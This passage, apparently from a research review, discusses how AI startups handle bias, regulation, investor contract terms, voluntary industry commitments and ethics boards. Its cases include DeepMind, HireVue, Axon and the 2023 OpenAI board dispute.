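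The founders' attitudes to racial bias varied widely. A handful of companies had designed their models to work equally well for different racial groups. Some founders had a commercial reason for this as well as a moral one, since a model that works only for some people is hard to sell abroad. Others knew that AI can reproduce racial bias but thought race was irrelevant to their own models, or that bias was a priority only in fields such as healthcare and finance. Several hoped to build their values into the product later and had made little progress. The founder view predicts this variation, but the companies also sold very different products, and some founders who saw no problem with theirs may have been right.

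### Privacy law and medical-device review

Most of the founders who discussed privacy law supported it, either because they thought people should control their own data or because they expected to do better than slower competitors. One company had avoided the strictest rules by staying out of places such as the EU, but its founder didn't expect that to work for long.

They were much less happy with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices that use AI. All but one of those who discussed its approval process found it legally or financially burdensome. One woman's company had moved away from AI products that she thought could save lives, partly because of the cost of approval, and now sold a more profitable product that she thought was less useful. The company had wanted to make a tool that could declare a test result normal, but she said the tool would have had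 to rule out every possible problem better than any human could. She also thought the FDA was harder on startups than on large companies it already knew.

Founders disagreed about whether the FDA's standards were too high. One thought the agency asked for relatively little data and that the real obstacle was money. This founder also said that approval had some commercial value because it impressed customers more than statistics did. Even founders who complained that approval slowed innovation accepted that patients needed protection from harmful products.

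Winecoff and Watkins offer two possible explanations for why the founders viewed privacy law and FDA review differently. One is that privacy law matches their belief in personal autonomy, while FDA review seemed to them to favour insiders. The other, more practical explanation is that privacy rules tend to apply to everyone in the same way, while FDA review varies from case to case and takes expertise and money to get through. If this is right, these founders objected more to a rule's cost and unpredictability than to being regulated. Some of them also weren't yet subject to strict privacy law, which may have made it easier for them to approve of it.

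Hopkins and Booth's interviewees were less interested in privacy law. Eight of the 17 said that GDPR and similar laws had not substantially affected their work. The exception was a large, publicly listed company, which had spent more than six months of engineering time on GDPR and had better data practices as a result. These answers can be reconciled with the 2021 survey, in which 63% of startups had experience of GDPR. An executive who had moved one employee to compliance for a month would count as experienced in the survey, but could still tell an interviewer that the law had changed nothing important.

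### What a shortage of money changes

Only 12 of the 17 people in Hopkins and Booth's sample were connected with startups, including one board member, two people from the same company and one from a late-stage company. The others came from two listed companies, a small real-estate firm, a city government and a venture capital firm. Hopkins and Booth relied mainly on other researchers' studies for a comparison with large technology companies.

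Most of the people Hopkins and Booth interviewed were worried about bias. The chief executive of a startup that sold machine-learning tools and advice called it the "biggest business concern" for companies using the technology. But nobody had an effective way to measure whether a model was fair. Companies mostly tested their models on examples that staff had chosen by hand. Several were deciding whether to do more testing themselves or wait for users to report mistakes. Users' reports were much cheaper and showed which errors mattered, but each mistake reduced users' trust in the company.

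In several cases, a company's safeguards depended on what it could afford. The pet-care startup that retrained its model on new dog videos kept every version of its model and data so that staff could trace what had changed. It could afford the storage only because it had won free credits from Google Cloud. To retrain less often, it added more varied data only when users' needs strictly required it. That kept the product stable, but the model continued to work less well for animals missing from the data. A shopping startup recommended only a small set of familiar brands because cleaning up other brands' data was too expensive. It had considered promoting a wider range but decided this was too risky while it was still trying to enter the market.

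Lack of money doesn't fully explain why startups don't test their models more. Someone at a healthcare startup called its model's blind spots low-risk because a mistake would mean a $300 procedure instead of a $50 or $60 one. Hopkins and Booth point out that the patient might disagree. The startup also expected the medical staff who used its product to catch the model's mistakes. More funding would have paid for better tests, but the company might still have thought they weren't needed.

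Hopkins and Booth also heard that teams used accuracy figures to keep investors happy, which could lead them to put off collecting more varied data. This supports what founders told Winecoff and Watkins about accuracy, and one of the two people Hopkins and Booth cite for this point was a venture investor.

### Newer evidence on company size

The most recent comparison of startups with large companies is in the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, who found that startups struggle more to support responsible-AI work. They base this finding on older evidence than the review's date suggests, citing six studies published between 2020 and 2022, including the Bessen survey and the two sets of interviews described above. The difference is one of degree, because more than 120 of the 161 studies they reviewed mention companies giving this work a low priority.

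According to the review, companies have changed how they organise the work. Until about 2022, researchers mostly found individual enthusiasts improvising. Studies published since 2023 more often describe dedicated staff, routine tests for fairness and required documentation. Many more people also use free software for measuring bias, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn, which should help startups because they no longer have to build their own. But a company with four employees can't set up a steering committee or hire an AI ethics specialist, so large companies may have moved further ahead even if startups have improved. Deng and colleagues say it is an open question how a small company should assign responsibility for this work.

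They also reviewed a study in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then used selected ones to argue that their model was fair. Those practitioners could truthfully report that they tested for bias, which is a reason to be careful with surveys in which companies say they do.

*Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) is a newer survey that separates companies by size. In August and September 2024, well after the release of ChatGPT, Baldwin and colleagues surveyed 414 people in various AI-related roles across 43 countries. In written comments, people at mid-sized companies and in government described firmer ethical frameworks than people in smaller or less structured workplaces. They also tended to know more about most principles of AI ethics. This is only weak evidence that small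 startups do less, because the survey's small companies need not be startups and its participants were recruited through online forums and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

How people put the principles into practice also depended heavily on their role. Managers and the analysts who decide what a system should do were more likely to build ethical guidelines into development and documentation, while developers were more likely to check a model's outputs or test how well it worked for different groups. Startups mostly hire engineers first, so if they follow the same pattern, some very small companies may test their models without written principles. The 2021 survey would have counted such a company as having no principles, and if the company had dropped biased data after a test, the survey would not have recorded that as a costly step.

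## What investors ask for and what they can enforce

The 2021 survey did not show that investors make startups more careful. Companies with later-stage institutional funding were, if anything, less likely to have ethical principles. The contracts that founders sign when they raise money set out which promises an investor can enforce. Venture capital associations in the United States and Britain publish model contracts that now include statements about AI. Only the British contract deals directly with harm to the public, and if a company's statement about harm is false, any damages go to the investors.

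### Powers before and after the deal

Investors have the most influence before they invest. Their staff and lawyers check the company, a process called due diligence, by questioning the founders and reading documents the company has collected in an online folder called the data room. Investors can ask for anything, including safety test results, and decline to invest if they don't like the answers. But they can't force the company to do anything, and a founder with several offers can choose an investor who asks for less.

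Orrick's *Part 1* (2026), a guide for founders from a law firm that helped draft the British contract, reports that investors now look closely at how startups manage AI, including how they get their data and whether anyone can explain a model's decisions. Orrick's *Part 2* (2026) gives founders a checklist to use before talks with investors. The questions under its heading on AI output cover who owns the output and whether it infringes anyone else's rights, but not whether a wrong answer could injure someone.

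Once an investor has paid, it depends on the rights it negotiated. A warranty is a statement of fact in the contract, and the company is liable if it is false. A covenant is a promise to do or not do something after the deal. A side letter is a separate agreement that gives one investor extra rights.

| Investor's power | What it can achieve | Who can use it | If the company doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|---|
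| Checks before the deal | Answers, documents and changes that the investor wants before paying | Any possible investor | The investor can walk away |
| Warranties | Disclosure of problems that exist when the company signs | Investors who signed, often only if the lead investor agrees | The company may owe them damages |
| Covenants | Action after the deal, such as testing before each launch | Investors who signed | Damages or a court order |
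| Information rights | Accounts and any other reports that the contract lists | Investors who hold the right | A court order, if the investor notices that something is missing |
| Side letters | Extra promises to one investor | That investor | Damages or a court order |
| Board seats | A vote and access to board papers | The investor's director | The other directors can outvote this one without breaking any promise |

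A covenant suits safety best of these because it applies to what the company does next. An investor could make a startup promise to test every new model before release. Under the British model contract, BVCA's *Subscription Agreement*, the parties accept that damages alone may not make up for a broken promise, so an investor can ask for an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. In principle, a judge could use one to halt the launch of an untested model.

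The British association, now called UK Private Capital, did not add a safety covenant when it revised its documents for AI in February 2025. Its *Model Documents for Early Stage Investments* (2025) lists covenants on bribery, money laundering, tax evasion, sanctions, governance and financial procedures. An investor can still add a safety covenant, but the company and its investors could later agree to delete it without anyone else's consent.

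Paying in instalments would give an investor a simpler remedy. A note in the US model contract, NVCA's *Series A Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement* (2024), describes deals in which investors pay in stages, usually when the company reaches agreed milestones. One milestone could be passing an outside safety test, and if the product failed, the investor could withhold the next payment. But by then the investor would own part of the company and might not want to leave it short of cash.

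Side letters can contain almost anything. Under the US contract, a company has to tell new investors, but not the public, about side letters it has already signed. Founders can also ask for private safety terms, as DeepMind's did when they sold the company to Google.

Investors' information rights mainly cover finances. The British contract states that investors can see the company's record of personal data breaches on request, but its AI section has no similar provision for cases in which the company's AI hurt someone. The 2025 revision lets boards withhold some information from investor-appointed directors and observers. Davis Polk, a law firm, describes this as a general power, but UK Private Capital, which publishes the documents, says the wording is optional and only for strategic investors, meaning those with more than a financial interest in the company. Strategic investors may include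 large technology companies, whose staff could be unusually good at judging a startup's safety tests but might also work on a competing product.

A director appointed by an investor can ask to see test results and vote against a launch. Investors can also press a company without a vote, and not always towards caution. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) recounts how several of OpenAI's investors pushed for Sam Altman's return as chief executive after the board fired him, following tension over how much to prioritise business expansion. He got his job back, and Microsoft, the largest investor, gained an observer's seat on a redesigned board. The startups discussed here are far smaller than OpenAI was and would find it even harder to ignore their investors.

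### What the AI warranties cover

Lawyers use the model contracts as a starting point and change them for each deal. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) calls the US documents the industry benchmark, and Orrick reports that the British ones are less universal but increasingly influential. Both sets contain wording in square brackets, which the parties can keep or delete. The entire US warranty on AI is in brackets. Signed contracts are private, so it is hard to know how often the parties keep it.

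| The company states that it... | Contract | Whom this mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| follows the licence terms of the AI tools it uses | Both, but generative AI only in the US one | Investors and the tools' suppliers |
| hasn't put trade secrets or sensitive personal information into tools that learn from them | US | Investors, and the people the information is about |
| hasn't used generative AI in a way that it believes would weaken its ownership of important work, such as code | US | Investors |
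| follows the licences and website terms that apply to other people's data it trains on | British | Investors and the data's owners |
| complies with AI and data-protection law | British; the US one covers legal use of generative AI tools | Investors and the public |
| has, and follows, policies to prevent inaccurate, biased or harmful results, with human oversight | British | The public |
| keeps explanations of decisions made with AI that regulators can read | British | The public |

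The US warranty is almost entirely about what the company owns and whether someone might sue over it. It covers generative AI tools, which produce output such as text, images or code in response to a prompt. Orrick still described it this way in April 2026, after the association had revised its documents. If a startup's engineers write code with an AI assistant and the startup sells a model that detects tumours in scans, the warranty covers the assistant. If the detector isn't generative, the startup could truthfully make every statement in the warranty even if the detector missed one tumour in five. Other parts of the contract cover compliance with the law in general, but missing tumours isn't necessarily illegal.

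The British warranties cover all kinds of AI, including the tumour detector. Orrick summarises them as requiring that AI systems do not pose a risk or cause harm, but the contract is less strict. In it, the company states only that it has "appropriate policies and procedures" to ensure this and that it follows them. A company whose product injured a patient might still have told the truth about its policies. But the policies are supposed to "ensure" that the AI doesn't produce inaccurate or unfair results, which few companies could honestly promise. The companies in Hopkins and Booth's study had no good way to measure fairness, so they would have had trouble giving this warranty.

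Some warranties could protect the public indirectly. A startup that rents its model has to follow its supplier's terms. If those terms forbid using the model to give medical advice, a startup that does so anyway would be making a false statement to its investors by warranting that it complies. Investors also have their own reasons to care about harm. Orrick justifies fairness warranties partly by the need to protect the company's reputation and market position, which is the argument behind the market view.

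A startup that can't truthfully give a warranty can list the exceptions in a separate document, called a disclosure letter in Britain and a disclosure schedule in the US, and then it isn't liable for them. A founder could disclose that the company has no policy on harmful results, and the investor could still invest. According to a note in the US contract, the main purpose of the warranties is to get companies to disclose such exceptions.

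Answering investors' questions may still change what a founder does. A ten-person company may not have considered who checks the model's answers until a lawyer asks for its policy. Orrick advises founders to review their use of AI and fix the gaps before negotiating. It also suggests that listing problems openly may make a better impression than arguing over the wording. Disclosing them would give investors a fuller picture of the risks.

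This happens fairly late in a startup's life, because both contracts are designed for Series A rounds. Most startups that raise seed money don't get that far within two years, so many may have products in use long before they see these questions. The warranties also cover only the day the company gives them. If the company drops its policy on harmful results a week later, its original statement is still true, and only a covenant would require it to keep the policy.

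### When a statement is false

The investors can claim damages if the company's statement was false and it hadn't disclosed the problem. Under the British contract, an investor normally needs consent to make a claim, either from the lead investor, who usually negotiates the deal, or from a majority of the investors in the round. The standard draft gives them 18 months to notify the company. A biased tool for screening job applicants could easily be in use for longer than that before anyone noticed the bias. Unless the company was dishonest, the investors together can't recover more than they put in, apart from legal costs in some versions. The contract gives people outside it no right to enforce the warranties.

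Suppose an investor pays $5 million for 20% of a startup that makes such a tool, which values the company at $25 million. The startup has said it follows a policy for preventing biased results, but it has no such policy, and the tool rejects qualified applicants. The investor claims damages, and the company pays it $1 million. The company is then worth $1 million less, so the investor's 20% stake loses $0.2 million and the investor nets $0.8 million. The founders and other shareholders bear that $0.8 million.

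The rejected applicants get nothing, and would have to bring their own case under discrimination law against a company that now has $1 million less to pay them. If the company spends $200,000 a month, it has also lost five months of runway that it might have used to fix the tool.

Even the investor may decide that a claim isn't worth making. If the dispute scared off customers and cut the company's value by another $4 million, the investor's stake would lose a further $0.8 million, cancelling the gain before any legal fees. Such claims seem to be rare. According to a note in the US contract, venture investors don't expect to sue over statements that founders made in good faith. Marriott Harrison's *BVCA model documents for early stage investments updated* (2023) explains that the British drafters dropped a minimum size for claims because investors seldom bring claims.

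If the founders also gave the warranties and paid the $1 million themselves, the company would lose nothing and the investor would keep all of it. The British association made the company solely liable in 2023, but Norton Rose Fulbright, another law firm, reports that many investors still want founders to give the warranties too, and Orrick describes this as standard in Germany. Founders who could lose their own savings have a good reason to check that a safety policy exists, but also to negotiate for a vaguer warranty.

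### The Responsible Innovation Labs commitments

Contracts apply to one deal at a time, but in 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit that Hemant Taneja of General Catalyst co-founded, tried to get investors to apply the same standards to all their AI startups. It thought that none of the many existing AI initiatives focused enough on startups. In its *Overview* that summer, it proposed a guide that would also be an "accountability mechanism" for founders and investors. Its working group included people from Meta, Salesforce and Anthropic, along with several startup executives.

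The plan sounded fairly demanding at first. In October, Fortune (2023) reported that signatories would agree to disclose safety evaluations, submit to regular audits and make the improvements these called for. The group published the final commitments on 14 November, at an event in San Francisco with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. There were five promises:

- to get a startup's whole organisation to support responsible AI
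- to build trust by being open about its AI
- to forecast the risks and benefits of the technology
- to "audit and test to ensure product safety"
- to keep making improvements

A startup's own engineers could do the auditing and testing in the fourth promise, which is much less demanding than submitting to an outside audit. It is unclear whether the group weakened its plan or Fortune overstated it. The commitments came with a longer guide, which included suggestions for running safety tests and organising a team to do the work.

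Axios (2023) counted 35 investors among the first signatories, including General Catalyst, Lux Capital and Mayfield. Their reasons largely matched the market view. A partner at Lux Capital said the firm wanted people to adopt AI widely, and that this would happen only if they were comfortable with it. Gaurab Bansal, who ran Responsible Innovation Labs, argued that building in responsibility at the start was more efficient, and that large companies' methods weren't practical for young startups.

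The US Commerce Department had commented on the drafts, and one of its officials had earlier called such commitments a possible "bridge to regulation", according to Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023). Raimondo presented the commitments as a way to get smaller companies to make the kind of promises the White House had already obtained from the largest AI developers.

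Nobody had the job of enforcing the commitments. Government Technology's *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety Principles With Federal Backing* pointed out the day after the launch event that they lacked a clear enforcement mechanism. Bansal said in InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* that founders would watch whether investors kept their commitments, and investors would watch founders. This is a weak check, because a founder who needs money has little reason to complain that an investor asked too few questions about safety, and both may be happy to launch sooner.

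Other investors attacked the commitments immediately. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, reposted an announcement of them with the words "Absolutely not". *Responsible Innovation Lab*, in the AI newsletter Ben's Bites, described widespread mockery of the signatories, including jokes that founders now had a list of investors to avoid. If some founders did avoid them, signing hurt these firms, and any firm that asked more of startups than its rivals did could expect to lose deals. But investors on both sides of the argument over AI were also advertising themselves to founders, as Axios observed that December, so signing may have attracted some deals too.

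The list continued to grow despite the criticism. By February 2024 it had more than 100 signatories, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, though these included other people and organisations in the technology industry as well as funds. The firm predicted, about three months after the launch, that investors who had signed would want to see testing plans, forecasts of risk and evidence of red teaming before they invested. If they did, the commitments would have some force, because a startup could lose an investment by ignoring them.

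There is no public sign that anyone checked whether it came true. The group doesn't appear to have published an audit of its signatories or removed any for breaking their promises. It did stay active after the initial publicity. The Startups and Society Initiative, which made tools for founders who wanted to build companies responsibly, merged its work into the group's, and the Ford Foundation approved a $500,000 grant for the group's general work from March 2025 to December 2026. It is unclear how many signatories still used the commitments by the end of that period.

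### Assessments of venture firms

In December 2023, a month after the commitments came out, Amnesty International (2023) and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published research on leading venture firms and generative AI. They concluded that these firms were "largely failing" to address risks and actual harms, including through human-rights due diligence, which means checking whether an investment could contribute to violations of people's rights. They also noted that some leading investors, such as Andreessen, openly opposed such checks. Firms that object to the checks on principle are probably harder to persuade than firms that have never considered them.

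Amnesty judged whether firms met a standard for investigating and dealing with risks. A firm could fail it and still back mostly harmless companies, or run thorough checks and then ignore the results. *Will US Venture Capital Rise to the Challenge of Responsibility* (Barba and Weinstein, 2023) looked more closely at how firms work, using 15 interviews, sessions with six US firms and workshops with 15. Firms that send people to a workshop on responsibility are probably more interested in it than most.

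A few investors say they do more than check a startup before a deal. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* asks investors to consider an investment's effect on free and open societies, and to "insist on a vigorous monitoring and management program" for as long as they hold it. Such monitoring could catch a startup that abandoned its safety policy after the deal, which a warranty could not. But these principles are voluntary too, and investors would need a covenant or information rights to make a reluctant founder cooperate. Radical Ventures, a firm that specialises in AI, was among the early signatories of the Responsible Innovation Labs commitments, but signing a public pledge doesn't add a safety condition to a startup's contract.

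Funds that invest only in AI safety companies have less need for such a condition, because they choose founders who already share their aims.

The most convincing evidence would be a case where a safety condition changed a decision, such as an investor withholding a payment until a startup fixed a fault. No such case seems to be public. Some may have gone unreported, since investors seldom announce the deals they turned down and startups have good reason to keep quiet about failed safety checks.

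## Ethics boards at young AI companies, and why several ended

A founder who wants a lasting check on the company can set up an ethics board, a group of insiders or outsiders who advise on the company's decisions on ethical grounds and can sometimes veto them. The founder view is that such a board can withstand commercial pressure if it gets real power early, while the legal view is that it needs legal protection. Several well-known boards have collapsed or lost a dispute, but hardly any of them belonged to early-stage startups.

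### What decides a board's power

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company faces when it creates such a board. The paper is mainly for developers of the most advanced models, but a ten-person company would face the same questions.

An ethics board's independence depends partly on who appoints its members. The company normally chooses the first members, or a committee that will choose them. If the company also chooses their successors, it can gradually fill the board with people who agree with it, so Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if it picks its own new members. They also think a company should never be able to remove members because it dislikes their decisions.

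Most boards can only advise. A company can give a board a veto by setting it up as a separate legal entity and signing a contract that makes its decisions binding. Even then, the board can't physically stop a launch, and a company that ignores it faces, at worst, legal liability for breach of contract. A board made up of employees is weaker still, because senior managers can disband it. In April 2023, the only ethics board Schuett and colleagues knew of that could make binding decisions was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on what stays on Facebook and Instagram.

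A board also needs to know what the company is doing. Employees hear about projects through their work, but outsiders mostly see what managers choose to show them, and managers can leave things out, send them late or bury them in long documents. An outsider could interview everyone at a ten-person startup in a day or two, if the founder allowed it.

The right to publish gives an advisory board some influence, since a company may find it embarrassing to ignore public advice. A company that funds its board directly can weaken that influence by threatening to stop. Meta reduces this problem by paying several years of funding into a trust in advance.

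Meta's board and the one at Axon, which makes Tasers, show how much the choices can vary. Neither company is a startup.

| | Meta's Oversight Board | Axon's ethics board, 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the first members | A special committee | The company's directors |
| Number of members | 22 | 11 |
| Power | Binding decisions about content | Advice |
| Workload | Part-time | Two official meetings a year, and contact in between |
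| Pay | Reportedly a six-figure salary | $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting |
| Openness | Keeps its minutes private, but has let reporters into some meetings | Published two annual reports |

A startup could afford something like Axon's board. A member who attended both meetings earned $15,000 a year, so three members on the same terms would cost $45,000 a year. That is less than a quarter of one month's spending for a startup that spends $200,000 a month. But a startup that updates its product every week would release about 26 versions between meetings. Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams may check risks less carefully if they think the board is checking them.

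### DeepMind and Lucid

DeepMind was four years old when Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million, according to Fortune (2019). Its founders wanted an ethics board as part of the sale. 9to5Google reported that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, was setting one up inside Google to consider the possible downsides of advanced AI, although he joked that the researchers were still playing Atari games. The board therefore came long before DeepMind had a very powerful system, as supporters of the founder view would want.

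Outsiders learned very little about what the board did. Some time after the sale, an article on The Living Library, an online digest, noted that nothing public had come of it. Futurism, summarising an investigation by the magazine *1843*, reported that Hassabis and the original team, not Google, controlled the board. That would have protected the board from Google's managers, but Google still owned the company. The founders spent years asking for more independence, including through a legal structure like a nonprofit's, so that no single company would control powerful AI. Google ended those talks in 2021 without agreeing.

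DeepMind's work in British health care could have tested its ethics board. Fortune reports that DeepMind's first product there was an app called Streams, and that the work drew heavy criticism. There is no public sign that the board reviewed it. DeepMind later had an internal Institutional Review Committee, but it is unclear whether this grew out of the earlier board. Schuett and colleagues say the committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. By then, DeepMind had been part of Google for years.

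Lucid, in Austin, Texas, was closer to an ordinary startup. It was founded in 2008 and sold Cyc, a system built on a large store of common-sense knowledge, to customers such as hospitals. Its chief executive, Michael Stewart, declined to give Xconomy details of its fundraising (*Austin’s Lucid Aims to Make Artificial Intelligence More Human*), and its number of employees isn't public, so it's unclear whether Lucid was early-stage in the sense used here.

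Stewart and the legal expert Kay Firth-Butterfield set up Lucid's Ethics Advisory Panel, whose members included the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and the physicist Max Tegmark. Elektor's *Ethics Advisory Panel Guides AI into the World* (2016) suggested that Lucid might be the first commercial AI company to have one.

The panel could only advise, but its design was otherwise careful. It had its own budget, and Lucid created it before deciding how to market the product. Elektor also reports that the panel's head answered to the chairman of the company's board instead of the chief executive. But The Living Library describes Stewart as both chairman and chief executive. If that is right, the panel's head reported to the chief executive after all. Small companies will often have this problem, because a founder may hold every senior post, leaving nobody independent to report to.

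No decision is publicly known to have tested Lucid's panel, and it is unclear when or why the panel stopped. Firth-Butterfield later became head of AI at the World Economic Forum, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. Xconomy's *Austin Group Joins Other Tech Efforts to Promote Responsible AI Use* reports that Stewart helped found AI Global, a group that promotes responsible AI. A panel at a small company depends heavily on one or two such people, and when they move on, it can lapse without anyone deciding to close it.

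### Google's council and HireVue's board

Google was 20 years old and one of the world's largest companies when it announced an outside AI council in March 2019. O'Brien and Lerman report in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that one of the eight members withdrew within days. More than 2,400 employees then signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over past comments they considered anti-trans and anti-immigrant. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it.

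The council was meant to advise Google at four meetings a year, but no product decision had tested it. The dispute was about who should sit on it, and Schuett and colleagues cite that dispute to argue that a committee should have enough time to choose the first members. Google's employees had no formal power over the council, but their opposition ended it. Earlier employee protests had also led Google to drop Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video.

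Clarifai, a much smaller AI company, also worked on Project Maven. It doesn't seem to have had an ethics board, and Liz O'Sullivan, an employee who objected, left. O'Sullivan told O'Brien and Lerman that government regulation would be needed even if companies kept setting up boards. O'Sullivan thought large companies that appoint a board with no authority to restrain them seem to be "doing it for the press of it all".

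HireVue's board faced a clearer question about a product, the company's software for assessing job applicants from video interviews. HireVue (2019) announced the board of outside experts to advise on bias, privacy and the ethical development of AI. At the time, the software analysed applicants' facial expressions. HireVue wasn't a small startup either, as it was founded in 2004 and had about 700 corporate clients by early 2021. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021).

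In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis. In SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, chief data scientist Lindsey Zuloaga said that people's expressions often matched their words closely, so the software usually didn't need to analyse the expressions. The chief executive, Kevin Parker, told Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) that the feature had been useful to customers but "wasn't worth the concern", and acknowledged that public outcry had played a part.

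It is unclear what the advisory board had recommended, and Wired doesn't mention it. The board may have argued against facial analysis in private, but the outcry and the feature's limited value could explain the decision on their own. HireVue also paid an outside firm to audit its software for bias. Fortune (2021) said public relations might have been part of the motive but the company seemed sincere. HireVue later cited the board as part of its record on ethics, so the board had some value as advertising whether or not it changed the product.

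### Axon and the power to resign

Axon was almost 30 years old and publicly traded when nine of the 11 members of its ethics board publicly resigned in June 2022. The company had announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board first. The board could advise Axon and publish reports, but it could not stop a product, and Axon could announce one without showing it to the board.

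Defenders of advisory boards can reply that resigning is itself a power. Schuett and colleagues list it, along with publishing the board's decisions, among the ways a board without a veto can put pressure on a company. Axon's case supports them to some extent, because the company paused the drone project within days of announcing it. But many other people had also criticised the drone, so the resignations may not have been decisive. A company can also restart a paused project, and the members who had resigned would no longer be there to object. Later in 2022, Axon announced a new council with the narrower job of commenting on a limited number of products from the point of view of racial equity.

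Threatening to resign may be more useful than resigning, since members can do it more than once. Successful threats are less likely than resignations to become public, so the known cases probably understate what advisers achieve this way. At a startup, the effect would depend on whether investors noticed. If the founder had named three advisers in a presentation to investors, losing them a month before a funding round could make it harder to raise money, even though few newspapers would report their departure from a ten-person company.

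### OpenAI's directors

OpenAI's board had much more power than any of these. As the company's board of directors, it had legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, and it governed a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity. OpenAI was well past the early stage by November 2023, when it was almost eight years old and had about 700 employees.

On 17 November the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. It also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, which left four directors. According to Fan and Nguyen, the board had nine members at the end of 2022, but three left during 2023, two over possible conflicts of interest or outside ambitions and one without a stated reason. On a nine-member board, the four remaining directors would have needed a fifth vote for a majority.

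The board said it removed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with it. One source attributed the dispute to a cultural divide, with Altman and Brockman favouring commercialisation and others favouring the nonprofit mission. The directors were therefore deciding who should run the company, and their statement did not mention a particular launch or safety test, so the case is weak evidence about whether a board can veto an unsafe product.

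The OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman is a better test of formal power. Nearly 670 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless Altman and Brockman came back and the board resigned. If they had left, the directors would have been in charge of about 30 employees. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Five days after the firing, Altman was chief executive again, and only one of the four directors, Adam D'Angelo, remained on the new board.

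The OpenAI board's defeat fits neither the founder view nor the law view well. OpenAI's founders had given the board real power from the start, and the directors had a legal right to fire Altman that no court took away. They lost because the staff and investors could leave. A small startup would be even more exposed to such departures. If three of its ten engineers walked out, it might be unable to maintain its product, let alone test it.

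### How much a few failures can show

These boards are well known partly because they failed, and nobody seems to have counted how many startups have one, so the cases can't show how often boards fail. Six collapsed boards, for example, would be a 75% failure rate if eight AI companies had set one up, but only 3% if 200 had.

Boards that work may also go unnoticed, since a startup whose advisers talked it out of a harmful feature would have little reason to announce this. Schuett and colleagues describe boards that were still operating in 2023, such as Microsoft's AETHER committee, which advises the company's leaders on AI. But these belonged to large companies that could afford them, so they are weak evidence about a startup with nine months of cash.

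The failures also had different causes. Google's council broke up over its membership and Axon's because the company bypassed it, while OpenAI's directors lost the support of staff and investors. Lucid's panel may not have failed at all. OpenAI's case shows that the legal power to fire a chief executive doesn't guarantee that a board will get its way. Such power could still be useful, since a different board might have acted at a better time or explained itself more fully to the staff.

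### A safety committee required by law

To create something more permanent than a voluntary board, Fan and Nguyen propose that US states amend their corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board of directors. Its three members would all be independent directors with expertise in AI safety, drawn from universities, AI laboratories and other companies. They would keep up with the technology's risks and benefits, recommend rules for the company and require regular audits. They would also work on "superalignment", OpenAI's term for controlling AI systems much more capable than people.

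The model for a legally required ethics committee is the audit committee at publicly traded US companies, which oversees the accounts and handles whistleblower complaints. The ethics committee would have some advantages over the boards described above. A company couldn't dissolve it after a week of bad publicity, and its members would be directors, so they could vote as well as give advice.

Fan and Nguyen admit that listed companies have far more money than startups, which need nearly all of theirs to grow, but they think the danger from AI justifies the cost. However, a seed-stage startup with the median four employees would also have almost as many safety directors as staff. If its board consisted of two founders and an investor, the committee would hold half the votes, which might be enough to block a launch. Many founders would refuse to give up so much control of a company they had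 just started.

Finding members could also be difficult. With three safety directors each, the 3,790 startups that Bessen and colleagues contacted for their survey would need 11,370. Some experts could sit on several boards, but they would have less time for each.

The committee might also be less independent than it sounds. Shareholders elect directors, and Fan and Nguyen point out that venture capital firms often hold most of the votes at startups they fund. Investors who found one set of experts too cautious could elect another. Fan and Nguyen suggest that NVCA, the investors' trade association, could publish the list of candidates. They also describe the committee as serving "the benefit of the shareholders", whose interests may differ from those of a patient or job applicant the product harms. Because a US company can choose the state in which it incorporates, founders could avoid the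 rule unless most states adopted it.

Limiting the rule to companies that train foundation models would answer some of these objections. Fan and Nguyen base their case on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and on experts' fears about extremely capable AI. Both are reasons to put safety directors on the boards of these companies, which can usually afford three more directors. The narrower rule would exempt the four-person startup, but it would also exempt a company like HireVue, whose software helped to screen more than six million videos of job interviews in 2020.

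## Ethics rules written by open research communities

Startups can also adopt ethics rules written by people outside the company. Researchers and volunteers who build AI in public have published ethical charters, free guides for founders and licences that ban harmful uses. Tens of thousands of AI models now carry licences of this last kind, including one from the startup Stability AI. There is much less evidence that the licences have stopped anyone from misusing a model. Most of the figures cover models and code shared online, often by students, hobbyists or employees of large companies rather than startups.

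### The BigScience charter

BigScience was a research project that built a large language model, BLOOM, in the open and released it in 2022. It involved more than 900 researchers and groups from 50 countries. Hugging Face, a startup that runs the main website for sharing AI models, coordinated the work. BigScience collected its members' opinions for an ethical charter, which experts in ethics and law then revised. The group aimed for consensus, and members had a right to object to any value they disagreed with.

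The charter separates values that matter for their own sake, such as diversity, from the means of achieving them, such as building a model that works in many languages. The first goal was to cover the 20 most widely spoken languages. Outsiders could check whether the project had done this, which they can't do with most companies' AI principles. *BigScience* (2022), a case study by members of the project, describes the charter as influencing every process involved in training BLOOM. This is the members' own account, and they had less reason than a startup to compromise on the charter because they trained the model on a French public supercomputer and had no customers.

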